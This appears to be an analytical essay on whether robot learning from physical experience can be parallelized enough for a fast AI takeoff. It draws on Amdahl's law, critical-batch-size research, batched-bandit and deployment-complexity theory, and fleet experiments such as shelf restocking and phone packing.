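# Can Learning from Physical Interaction Be Parallelized Enough for a Fast AI Takeoff?

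## Background: physical experience, calendar time and takeoff speed

Robots and self-driving cars acquire part of their skill from experience in the physical world. A machine acts, its sensors record what happened, and a training program uses the recording to improve the software that controls the machine. Faster computers shorten the training but not the physical events, such as a sleeve settling on a table. Developers therefore run many machines at once. A thousand robots gather a thousand hours of experience in one hour. But when a second experiment depends on the result of the first, it has to wait for that result, and extra robots can only repeat the first experiment.

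Robot learning can be measured in wall-clock time or in robot-hours. Wall-clock time is the calendar time that elapses, however many machines are working. Robot-hours are experience summed over all machines, so 100 robots running for one hour produce 100 robot-hours. More money and factories can increase robot-hours, but they do much less to speed up dependent rounds, which are cycles of acting, learning and redeploying that cannot start until the previous cycle has ended. If a skill takes twenty such rounds of one day each, learning it takes twenty days with either ten robots or ten thousand, unless the larger fleet learns more in each round and so needs fewer of them. How much a larger fleet reduces the number of rounds is an empirical question.

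### Takeoff and the two explosions

The answer matters to AI forecasters because several of them expect AI to improve very quickly once it can do AI research. They usually call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that changes the world on a large scale "takeoff". A fast takeoff is a transition, within about a year, from AI that matches human AI researchers to AI that transforms most work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives a usable definition of the starting point in its essay *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It is the moment when an AI company would make about as much research progress with its AIs alone as with its human researchers alone, where the humans may use no AI developed after 2020. Reaching the end point would require robots, because "most work" includes a great deal of cooking, nursing,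 building and repair.

Other forecasters define takeoff speed differently. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the clock time from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence, calling takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days and moderate if it took months or years. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* measures how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technologies such as batteries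 and spacecraft make in each calendar year.

These choices affect how much robots matter. AI could cross the threshold for cognitive tasks without any competent robots, but world output can hardly double in a year unless physical production speeds up too.

Two feedback loops could drive a fast takeoff, and physical experience affects them very differently. In a software intelligence explosion, AI does AI research inside data centres, without needing robots, and this research produces better AI, so progress accelerates with little growth in hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that the main delay in this loop is the three months or so needed to train a new leading model, and gave roughly even odds that the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

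An industrial explosion is growth in physical production that accelerates once machines can build more machines. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories, and predicts that this process will start later than the software explosion and run more slowly at first. One reason is that data on physical tasks are expensive to gather. Another is that a company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but needs years to manufacture millions of robots. Some growth could come earlier, with AI systems directing human workers, but robots can build more robots without human labor only once they can do a factory worker's job. A software explosion could therefore run its course without much physical learning, but an industrial explosion needs that learning to happen first. In a fast takeoff, all of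 this would have to fit into about a year.

### How a robot learns to fold a shirt

A policy is the trained program that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. One example task is folding a shirt, which several research groups use as a test because cloth has no fixed shape and a crumpled shirt almost never lies the same way twice. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that controls two arms with simple grippers. The policy receives images from three cameras, the current positions of the joints and grippers, and a written instruction, and it returns joint and gripper commands fifty times a second.

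Training usually begins with imitation. To teach a robot to fold shirts, for example, a person controls it remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records its sensor readings and motions. For a given instant in the recording, the model predicts the robot's next motion from the camera images and joint positions, and a program adjusts the model using the difference between that prediction and the motion the person commanded (Potter 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). After training on enough folds, the model copies the operators fairly well.

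Errors in copying tend to compound. If the gripper closes a centimetre short of the collar, the cloth bunches into a shape that no demonstration contains. The policy then has less relevant training data to draw on, and its next motion is likely to be worse. According to Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a web article on the same work, imitation can fairly easily produce a robot that succeeds half the time, and these compounding errors account for the gap between that robot and one that succeeds every time.

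The policy lacks on-policy experience, which is data that it produces itself, including its mistakes. Nobody can collect this data in advance, because which mistakes occur depends on the policy. One way to use it is coaching, where a person watches the robot fold clothes and takes over when it botches a sleeve. This records how to recover from a situation the robot actually gets into. *DeMaVLA* (2026), a clothes-folding model from the appliance maker Midea, trains on a mixture of demonstrations and these corrections.

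Reinforcement learning can do without the coach. The robot attempts the fold many times, each attempt earns a score, and training makes the actions behind good scores more likely. The hard part is tracing a bad result to its cause, since a crooked fold may go back to a poor grasp a minute earlier. Amin and colleagues train a second network, a value function, to estimate how far the shirt is from done. Their scoring deducts one point per time step and a large penalty for failure, so in a successful fold the value V is minus the number of steps still to go. The merit of an action, its "advantage", compares what the network expected before the action with what it expects k steps later:

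$$A_t = (r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+k-1}) + V_{t+k} - V_t$$

Here r is the score at each step. If the network predicts that 100 steps remain just before a tug at the sleeve, and that 80 remain ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, meaning the tug saved ten steps. The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled by whether its advantage passed a threshold. At run time, its instructions include the "good" label.

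Developers arrange these methods in two stages. Pre-training is broad training on a large mixed dataset, and post-training adapts the resulting model to particular robots or tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) pre-trained π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, on over 10,000 hours of robot data, then post-trained it on as little as 5 hours for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the most complex. Each stage makes up for a weakness in the other. A model learns little about recovering from mistakes from the careful demonstrations used in post-training, because they contain few. The messier pre-training data contain many mistakes but don't show a consistent, fluent way of folding.

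Dependent rounds appear when post-training includes practice. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues ran two rounds without any coaching. In each, four robots made 300 attempts between them, and the team then retrained the value function and the policy on everything collected so far. The first round took the success rate above 90%. The second mainly added speed, and over the two rounds the number of garments folded per hour rose by half. (Button-up shirts are harder: the final model stayed below 90% on those, and *π0.7* (2026), a later model from the same company, still has a button-up as its hardest laundry item.)

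A bigger fleet would have sped up data collection but not retraining. The limit was 200 seconds per garment, so 300 attempts would take at most 17 robot-hours, or a little over four hours of wall-clock time on four robots, excluding the time to reset the scene. Three hundred robots would have finished in under four minutes. Retraining would have taken just as long, and the second round would still have needed the policy from the first. Part of this delay is a design choice, since the team retrained in batches for convenience and regards continuous updating as a promising next step.

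Some of the practice can also move into simulation. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects robot learning to develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning, in this case in a simulator. The garment-folding system in Larchenko's *Learning to Fold* (2026) is a small example. It placed first of 62 teams in the simulated round of a contest and second in the real-world final. Moving it to real robots required camera alignment and new human corrections.

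### Why robot data differ from text

Language models were trained on text that people had written before anyone thought of building such models, but no comparable stock of robot experience exists. Potter cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good text are accessible. That is a thousand times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

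Online video does not fill the gap. A video of somebody folding a shirt shows where the cloth went, but not the commands that would make a given robot do the same, so a useful recording has to pair the images with motions. Even then, human hands differ from robot grippers. O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* that footage of human hands lacks the joint torques, touch signals and motor limits of any particular robot. The collection O'Shei describes, part of a million-hour corpus, adds continuous tracking of head and hands to make it easier to translate human movements into robot movements.

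Each hour of such material also takes an hour of human or machine time. Teleoperation occupies a robot and a person together, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings prove useful. Robot-free capture needs only a person, who is recorded at work with handheld grippers, gloves or head cameras. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a startup that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work. Robots already at work produce data as a by-product, which can be useful. When Physical Intelligence added recordings from Weave, a partner with laundry robots, to its pre-training data, human interventions per load fell by half.

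Expensive data collection isn't necessarily slow, though. O’Shei estimates that collecting data on NVIDIA's scale by teleoperation would take decades of fleet operation. For a million hours, that is true of a fleet of about six robots, but a thousand robots running round the clock would finish in six weeks, given operators for every shift.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether physical learning can run in parallel has three parts: whether many machines can collect experience at once, whether a learner can benefit from all of it at once, and whether developers can prove reliability in parallel. The evidence supports a different answer for each part.

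Collecting experience in parallel depends mostly on having enough machines, people and money. Amin and colleagues still relied on people to label outcomes, intervene and reset the scene. A person also reset the scene in the shirt-folding task of *ALOE* (2026), another method for improving policies through practice. Until someone automates these chores, a hundred times as many robots will need roughly a hundred times as many helpers.

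Learning from the experience is harder than collecting it. Three hundred robots that run the same policy on similar shirts will make many of the same mistakes. The extra attempts help measure those mistakes more precisely, but they cannot show what will go wrong after training corrects those mistakes, because no robot has yet run the corrected policy.

A policy may be reliable enough long before anyone can show that it is. According to *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, most useful real-world work requires a success rate of 97% to 99.9% or higher. Establishing 99.9% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent attempts without a failure. At 200 seconds each, those attempts take about 170 robot-hours, which a hundred robots could complete in under two hours. In theory, then, testing on shirts can be parallelized very well. In practice, it can be slower. West, writing for a company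 that sells data tools to robotics teams, reports in *The data layer tax for robot learning* that even a small real-world evaluation takes hours or days. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever retraining changes the policy. Trials in one laboratory are weak evidence of how a policy will perform in an unfamiliar home, and faults that develop over months of wear take months to appear.

LessWrong's *AI takeoff* raises the possibility that progress will be gradual if AI depends on real-world feedback that has to play out in real time, and *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* applies this idea to the data that robot fleets collect. Forethought argues instead that data shortages will slow AI without stopping it, because AI will by then have designed learning methods that need no more experience than a person does.

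## Theory: how much waiting can extra learners remove?

Computer engineers ran into the limits of parallel work long before roboticists did. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a job that they can share. Suppose one machine would spend a share s of its time on steps that must follow one another, and the rest on work that N machines can divide equally. The parallel speed-up is the time one learner needs to reach a given result, divided by the time N learners need. By Amdahl's law it equals

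$$S(N) = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

As N grows, (1−s)/N approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If 5% of the work is serial, the speed-up can never exceed 20. Nineteen robots reach a speed-up of 10, a hundred reach 16.8 and a thousand reach 19.6. In the shirt-folding practice of Amin and colleagues, one robot would need nearly 17 hours to make the 300 attempts in a round, so retraining would make up 5% of the round if it took 53 minutes.

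Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. Developers with more robots will usually attempt bigger jobs, and if the robot-hours grow while the serial steps stay the same, the serial share falls and the cap on speedup rises. But the serial steps still take just as many days, and for takeoff those days matter more than the speedup ratio. The law also takes the serial share, s, as given. That share depends on how a learner turns data into skill, which researchers have studied in two quite different ways.

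### Critical batch size

A neural network learns in steps. At each step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction to adjust the network's parameters to reduce its error) and adjusts the parameters slightly. The steps have to run one after another because each gradient depends on the parameters the previous step produced. Within a step, though, a thousand processors can handle a thousand examples at once.

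*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) works out how far larger batches can reduce the number of training steps. A gradient computed from a few examples is mostly noise. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so each step makes more progress. Once the average is nearly exact, further examples add almost nothing. The noise scale indicates how large a batch can get before this happens. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. With a batch of that size, a step makes half the progress that a perfect gradient would allow.

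Over a whole training run, this reasoning leads to a trade-off between the number of serial steps S and the number of examples E:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Here S_min is the fewest steps that can reach a given level of performance, however large the batches, and E_min is the fewest examples that can reach it, however many steps that takes. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, and a run at that batch size needs twice the minimum of both. Larger batches bring the number of steps closer to S_min, though never below it, and the number of examples needed soon rises steeply. For a run within 10% of the fewest steps, S/S_min is 1.1, so the left bracket is 0.1, the right one must be 10, and the run needs 11 times E_min. A run within 1% needs 101 times E_min.

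McCandlish and colleagues tested this on image recognition, language modeling and video games, and the curve fitted most of their training runs well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers to at least 10 million observations for the team version of the game Dota 2. It was larger for harder tasks, whose examples have less in common, and typically grew at least tenfold during training. If physical skills behave the same way, more learners can usefully work in parallel on complex tasks than on simple ones.

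Later measurements revised parts of the earlier findings. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. They used a stricter definition of critical batch size, the point at which a run needs 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, confirmed the dependence on data, and the trade-off formula fitted their runs well except at very small batches. In both studies the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data. A hundred times the data therefore allows batches about ten times as large, but the run still needs about ten times as many sequential steps.

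The noise scale has held up less well. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) restarted two language models from several points in their training and tried different batch sizes from each point to see which harmed training. The largest harmless batch was near zero at the start, grew quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude, so a team relying on that measure would have stopped adding parallel work far too early. Enlarging the batch during training cut the number of steps by 43% and produced a slightly better model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as an intuition about where returns diminish, not an exact estimate.

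The formula itself can fail. In *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied runs that keep the size of each adjustment constant for most of training, as is common for recent models. For modest targets, small batches needed the least data, as the formula predicts. For more demanding targets, larger batches reached the same error with both fewer steps and less data.

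### Why a gradient step is only an analogy for a physical trial

A robotics team can take thousands of gradient steps on one day's recordings without moving a robot arm. The physical wait comes from rounds of data collection that depend on earlier rounds. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, distinguishes these rounds from gradient steps, since a learner can update its policy many times before using a new policy to collect data. The minimum number of gradient steps therefore does not directly limit the number of robot rounds.

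The derivation also requires examples that are independent and come from an unchanging source. Robot data meet neither condition, because many robots folding similar shirts repeat the same mistakes, and the data change as the robots' policy changes.

Reinforcement learning with language models is a closer match, because the model generates its own training data. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with between 512 and 32,768 answers per update. Up to 8,192 answers, larger batches reduced the number of updates almost in proportion, provided that the team also adjusted the model by a larger amount at each update. Beyond that, the model learned less from each answer. The team notes that a larger batch saves wall-clock time only if it increases the processing rate by a larger factor than it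 increases the number of answers needed. The same rule would hold for robots. When the team doubled the batch without enlarging the adjustments, the model needed 67% more answers. If a robot fleet doubled its attempts per hour but needed 67% more attempts, it would finish only 1.2 times as fast.

The analogy is even weaker for value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to estimate how good each action is. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the estimated critical batch size and the batch size that worked best.

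### Choosing between options takes few rounds

Other theorists have counted the rounds directly. Their simplest problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses T times among K options, or "arms", whose average payoffs it doesn't know. Its regret is the total payoff it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. In the batched version, the choices are divided into M batches, and the learner sees results only at the end of each batch.

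Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat a group of patients at once and use the results to design the next trial. They analyzed two arms. Their policy tries both equally often until one is clearly better, and then uses only that one. With well-chosen batch lengths its regret is at most of the order

$$T^{\,1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

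apart from logarithmic factors. A learner that sees every result immediately can do no better than about √T in the worst case. For a million choices, leaving out constants and logarithms, two batches give a regret of about 10,000, three give 2,700 and five give 1,250. Unlimited feedback gives 1,000.

The number of batches needed to come close to the optimum grows as log log T, where T is the number of choices. Using base 2, that is 4.3 for a million choices and 5.3 for a trillion. So few batches are enough because an arm that survives a batch must be close to the best, so the next batch can be much longer without losing much reward.

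Gao, Han and colleagues extended the result to any number of arms in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019). They proved that on the order of log log T batches are enough, and that the learner needs that many even if it can choose the length of each batch as it goes. A stricter standard requires the learner to do especially well when one arm is clearly the best. Meeting it takes between about log T/log log T and about log T batches. The proofs assume independent payoffs with bell-shaped noise of variance 1, and a gap of at most √K between the best arm and any other.

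Some robot problems are like this. A team choosing among forty controller settings can test all forty on the first day, and a large fleet would find the best one in a few rounds. But this works only if every option is available from the start, and most of the interesting choices in a long task aren't available that early.

### Long tasks can take more rounds

A robot's earlier actions in a task affect what it can try later. Theorists usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process with S possible states, A possible actions and H steps per attempt. Each action affects which state comes next.

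Bai, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost*, asked how rarely a learner can change its policy and still learn well. They counted one switch for every combination of step and state at which the chosen action changes. For a task with H steps, S states and A actions, their algorithm makes at most on the order of H³SA·log(K/A) switches over K attempts. Its regret, the reward it loses relative to the best policy, is of the same order as that of a version that can update after every attempt. Any algorithm that makes fewer than HSA/2 switches will in the worst case keep losing reward in proportion to the number of attempts, because it can't try every action at every combination of step and state.

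Bai and colleagues also considered many machines practicing at once and pooling their results after each attempt. With N machines, the better of their two versions finds a policy within ε of the best possible total reward in

$$\tilde{O}\left(H^3SA + \frac{H^4SA}{\varepsilon^2 N}\right)$$

rounds, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The cost H³SA stays the same for any number of machines, while the rest falls as 1/N. This has the shape of Amdahl's law, but here it comes from an analysis of learning instead of an assumed serial share. For a ten-step task and an error of 0.1, the two costs are equal at about 1,000 machines, and a larger fleet helps less and less.

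This guarantee is for one algorithm, and a better algorithm can need fewer batches. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) gives one that needs only on the order of H + log log K batches, on a schedule fixed in advance. That number depends on the length of the task but not on the number of states and actions. The paper also proves that no algorithm with comparable regret can use fewer than about H/log_A(K) + log log K batches. An algorithm that rarely switches policies doesn't necessarily need few rounds. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) points out that a learner of the kind Bai and colleagues designed has to monitor its results constantly to know when to switch.

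The result closest to robotics concerns how many times a learner must deploy a new policy. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) observed that installing a new policy on robots can take physical labor and long waits, while collecting more attempts with a policy already in place is comparatively easy. They defined deployment complexity as the number of deployments an algorithm needs to return a policy within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Each deployment collects up to n attempts. The learner must fix n in advance, and n can grow only polynomially with the difficulty of the problem. Their analysis covers "linear" tasks, in which the reward and the chances of each next state are weighted sums of d numerical features of the situation and action.

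If every robot in a deployment has to run the same deterministic policy, the worst case requires on the order of dH deployments, and Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. If a deployment can mix policies, the minimum falls to the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d(nH) \rceil}$$

and another of their algorithms needs about H deployments, within a logarithmic factor of that minimum. A fleet can mix policies simply by giving different robots different ones. Variety within the fleet can therefore save far more waiting than additional copies of one policy.

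The number of deployments depends on H because robots must get through the early steps of a task before they can learn about the later ones. Robots that cannot yet flatten a shirt never see a flat one, so they learn nothing about folding its sleeves. One deployment teaches them to flatten it, and only the next can teach them about sleeves. A larger fleet helps a little, because some robots will get past the hard part by luck. But the chance of a lucky sequence falls exponentially with its length, so how far the fleet gets grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. For a task with 100 steps and 10 features, leaving out constants, the formula gives 20 deployments at 1,000 attempts each and 12.5 at a million attempts each, so collecting a thousand times as much data per deployment removes fewer than half of the deployments.

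Huang and colleagues note two ways around the limit. The first is to make exponentially many attempts, which would finish the exploration in a single deployment, but no real fleet could make that many. The second is to let the learner start from states spread over the whole task, which may lower the bound. This is often possible for robots. A teleoperator can demonstrate a complete fold, and a technician can put a half-folded shirt on the table, so practice on the late stages can begin on the first day. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to skills that people can demonstrate, though robots still need on-policy experience of them. It is more relevant to skills that nobody can yet demonstrate to a robot.

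Current algorithms are far from these limits. According to *A Tutorial*, theory suggests that a learner collecting T samples can manage with about log T policy switches under certain conditions, but current algorithms still switch almost in proportion to T. Better algorithms could therefore remove a good deal of waiting without adding robots.

### A simple model of calendar time

A rough formula connects these results to the calendar. It is an original simplification for illustration, and none of the papers above contains it:

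$$\text{time} \approx R \cdot d + \frac{E}{N \cdot u}$$

R is the number of dependent rounds, and d is the minimum length of each in days. E now stands for the robot-hours a skill requires, N for the number of robots, and u for the productive hours each robot works per day. Suppose a skill takes a million robot-hours and 30 rounds of at least two days each, and each robot works 20 productive hours a day.

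| Robots | Days collecting experience | Days waiting for rounds | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 60 | 560 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 100,000 | 0.5 | 60 | 60.5 |

The first tenfold increase in the number of robots saves 450 days, and the last saves four and a half. At about 830 robots, collecting data takes as long as the waiting between rounds, and with more robots, waiting takes up most of the time. A single robot would need 137 years, so in Amdahl's terms the serial share is only 0.12%. The greatest possible speed-up is therefore more than 800, but it still leaves two months of waiting.

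The formula adds the two delays, so it overstates the total if robots keep collecting useful data while developers retrain and test. With complete overlap, the fleet of 1,000 would need about 60 days instead of 110.

It also treats R as fixed, although a bigger fleet might learn more in each round. Suppose, for illustration, that rounds and robot-hours trade off along the critical-batch curve, and that 30 rounds and a million robot-hours are each twice the minimum needed. A fleet of 100,000 could then use 5.5 million robot-hours to get within 10% of the 15-round minimum, finishing in about 36 days instead of 60.5. The same plan would take the fleet of 1,000 about 308 days. Large fleets can thus reduce waiting somewhat by collecting extra data that smaller fleets would take too long to collect, but in this example no fleet could finish in less than 30 days.

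### Diminishing returns to parallel research

Economists use a different formula for research as a whole. In a 1995 growth model, Charles Jones made the output of new ideas proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers. λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, a hundred times as many researchers produce about 25 times as many new ideas.

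Takeoff models, including the one in the Open Philanthropy report, build in a penalty of this kind. In a simple version, the level of technology A improves at a rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

where L is research labor, c is a constant, and φ reflects whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. If AI systems do the research and their effective number grows in proportion to A, the exponents add up, and the growth rate rises over time only if λ + φ is greater than 1. With φ at 0.2, a λ of 0.9 produces accelerating growth, while a λ of 0.7 produces growth that gradually slows. A modest parallel penalty can thus decide whether a modeled explosion happens at all.

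Unlike the time model, however, N^λ has no ceiling. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 machines multiplies output by 25 if λ is 0.7, but makes learning only 1.8 times as fast in the example above. The power law suits a whole field, where additional workers can start new projects, while the time model better fits a single skill that needs a chain of rounds. With enough robots, developers could also teach a thousand skills at the same time, and the total wait would then depend on the longest chain rather than the sum of all the chains.

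### The missing numbers

None of this theory gives values of R or d for a real skill. The bounds leave out constant factors, so "on the order of H" could mean a tenth of H or a hundred times H. H is also hard to determine, because it depends on what counts as a step. A robot that folds a shirt in 200 seconds, receiving fifty commands a second, takes 10,000 steps, but a person might describe the same job as six stages. The two rounds of practice on T-shirts don't show how many rounds the skill needs in total, because they built on extensive earlier training. Experiments that vary the number of robots can measure the speed-up for particular tasks, but a speed-up alone doesn't show how many rounds a harder skill would take.

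The minimum length of a round is just as uncertain. It includes retraining, safety checks, installation and the shortest physical trial that can show whether the new policy works. That trial can take minutes for handling a shirt but far longer when physical wear matters. A year can fit 182 successive two-day rounds, but only 12 rounds of 30 days.

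## Experiments that vary the number of robots

Experiments with robot fleets have begun to measure some of the quantities that the theory leaves open. Google ran the first large ones. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick household and office objects out of metal bins for two months, which produced about 800,000 grasp attempts. A single arm would have needed 12 to 28 months at the same pace. The task suited parallel work because the arms needed little human help. Sloped bins kept objects from getting stuck in corners, the gripper's position reading helped to show whether it was holding anything, and people only had to switch on the system and change the objects. About half the attempts used random motions, which any number of robots can make at once. The other half used the latest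 version of a network that the team updated only four times, or about once every twelve days.

Gu, Holly and colleagues removed most of that delay in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016). Their program trains a network continuously on a shared store of experience, while each robot adds its attempts to the store and picks up the latest network before every new attempt. Robots learned to open a door this way without demonstrations. Gu and colleagues expected that, where data collection is the limiting factor, collecting data two or three times as fast might speed up learning by the same factor. QT-Opt, a Google grasping system from 2018, also combined real-robot collection with continuous training on shared experience, as Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues note in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). These early systems learned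 short skills, mostly from scratch, while recent fleets start from large pre-trained policies and practice tasks that can last several minutes.

### Four robots restocking shelves

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measurement of a parallel speed-up, using two-armed robots from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot. Each robot runs the current policy, records its attempt and uploads the recording to a shared buffer when the attempt ends. A learner in the cloud trains continuously on a mixture of fresh attempts and older demonstrations. The share of fresh data stays between 20% and 80%, rising when the policy predicts that data poorly. After every 25 training steps, the learner publishes a new policy, which reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. A robot switches to it only between attempts, so no recording mixes two policies. People also correct the robots,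 and these corrections go into the same buffer.

The team gave groups of one, two and four robots three hours each to improve at restocking grocery shelves, and measured how long each group took to reach 80% success. The speed-ups and robot-hours below are calculated from those times.

| Robots | Minutes to 80% success | Speed-up | Robot-hours to 80% | Success after three hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
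| 1 | 173.6 | 1 | 2.9 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 92.5% |

Four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one, an efficiency of about 60%. Pan and colleagues call the speed-ups approximately linear, which is generous, because linear scaling would have made four robots four times as fast. The four robots also used 65% more robot-hours than the single robot to reach the same level. The theory of critical batch sizes describes the same tradeoff, in which training takes less time but more data.

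Each speed-up can be used with Amdahl's law to estimate the serial share, which is the fraction of the single robot's time spent on steps that extra robots could not shorten. The two-robot time implies a serial share of 46%, while the four-robot time implies 22%. These estimates cannot both be right, because a serial share of 46% would cap the speed-up at 2.2 however many robots were used, and four robots exceeded that. A share of 22% would cap it at 4.6, so even a thousand robots would need about 38 minutes.

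Neither estimate is a reliable basis for predicting how a large fleet would perform. Pan and colleagues give one time for each fleet size, with no error range, and the single robot's time is especially uncertain. That robot crossed the 80% line six minutes before the experiment ended and finished only half a percentage point above it. In their main experiment, the team tested restocking with 200 trials, which gives a margin of error of five to six percentage points around 80%. Chance could therefore have made the measured crossing much earlier or later.

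Amdahl's law also does not account for variety in the robots' experience. Pan and colleagues suggest that a lone robot adapts too closely to the quirks of its own workstation, whereas several robots supply more varied experience, which would help larger fleets learn more from each hour. They leave open whether the speed-up stays close to linear in much larger fleets.

### One large batch or many small rounds

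Pan and colleagues also compared human demonstrations with robot practice. Adding 80 hours of human-collected data to a policy trained on half of their demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice in the loop raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours appear to be wall-clock time, so with four robots the practice may have amounted to 12 robot-hours. Even at 12 hours, practice raised the success rate about 40 times as much per hour as demonstrations did.

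Collecting data in parallel saves more calendar time for demonstrations than for on-policy experience. On-policy experience has to be collected partly in sequence, because new mistakes appear only after training has corrected the old ones.

The comparison therefore suggests that repeated rounds work better than one large parallel collection, but it doesn't settle the matter. Unlike the demonstrations, the practice data came from situations the policy got into itself, and they also arrived while the policy was changing. A single large batch of attempts and corrections from the starting policy would have separated the two effects. Pan and colleagues came closest to that test by comparing two training methods with and without the continuous loop. Both coaching and RECAP, Amin and colleagues' method of practicing in rounds and labeling each action as good or bad, did better inside the loop.

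RECAP's results on cardboard boxes show why one round of practice can be misleading. In each of two rounds, Amin and colleagues collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. With a limit of ten minutes per attempt, each round took at most 160 robot-hours, so 160 robots could collect its data in an hour. The robots completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, and output doubled only after the second. A team that had stopped after one round would have concluded that practice did harm. But the second round also doubled the amount of practice data, and Amin and colleagues say that this longer task needs more data, so a larger first round might have produced some of the same improvement.

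### Ninety-six robots packing phones

The largest of these experiments used fleets of up to 96 robots, 24 times as many as the shelf-restocking test. Yu and colleagues, from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, trained the robots on tasks such as packing a phone. The robot has to put a manual, cable, charger, case and phone into their places in a box and then close the lid, which takes two to three minutes. The team's approach, called Collective Experience Learning, begins with demonstrations and coaching, after which the robots learn only from their own attempts.

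People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and the learner imitates actions only from the successes. The failures determine which successes it trains on most. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt stopped, and turns each frame into a list of numbers that describes the camera images and joint positions. It then searches the stored successes for similar stretches, including ones in which the same movements took up to twice as long. The program extends each of the ten closest matches by a second on either side and makes them more likely to appear in training. For example, after a robot topples the lid, the learner trains more on recordings in which other robots placed it properly.

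The program keeps a weight w for every one-second passage of successful action. After each failure that finds a match, it updates the weight to

$$w_{new} = 0.88\,w_{old} + f$$

where f is the fraction of the passage that the matches cover, between 0 and 1. Training draws passages in proportion to their weights. A new passage starts at 0.5. If it matched every failure, its weight would climb towards 1/(1 − 0.88), or 8.3, while passages that never match fade away. This selection matters a great deal. With 16 robots the full method reached 86.7% success, but when the team drew passages evenly from all the successes, the rate was 64.2%, well below the 79.2% at which practice began.

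Yu and colleagues varied the number of robots but kept the collection time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also gathered more experience in total. They tested each policy 120 times on two robots that were not used in training. The intervals below are calculated from their counts.

| Robots in training | Successes in 120 trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 95 | 79.2% | 71.1–85.5% |
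| 4 | 61 | 50.8% | 42.0–59.6% |
| 8 | 85 | 70.8% | 62.2–78.2% |
| 16 | 104 | 86.7% | 79.4–91.6% |
| 32 | 111 | 92.5% | 86.4–96.0% |
| 64 | 114 | 95.0% | 89.5–97.7% |
| 96 | 118 | 98.3% | 94.1–99.5% |

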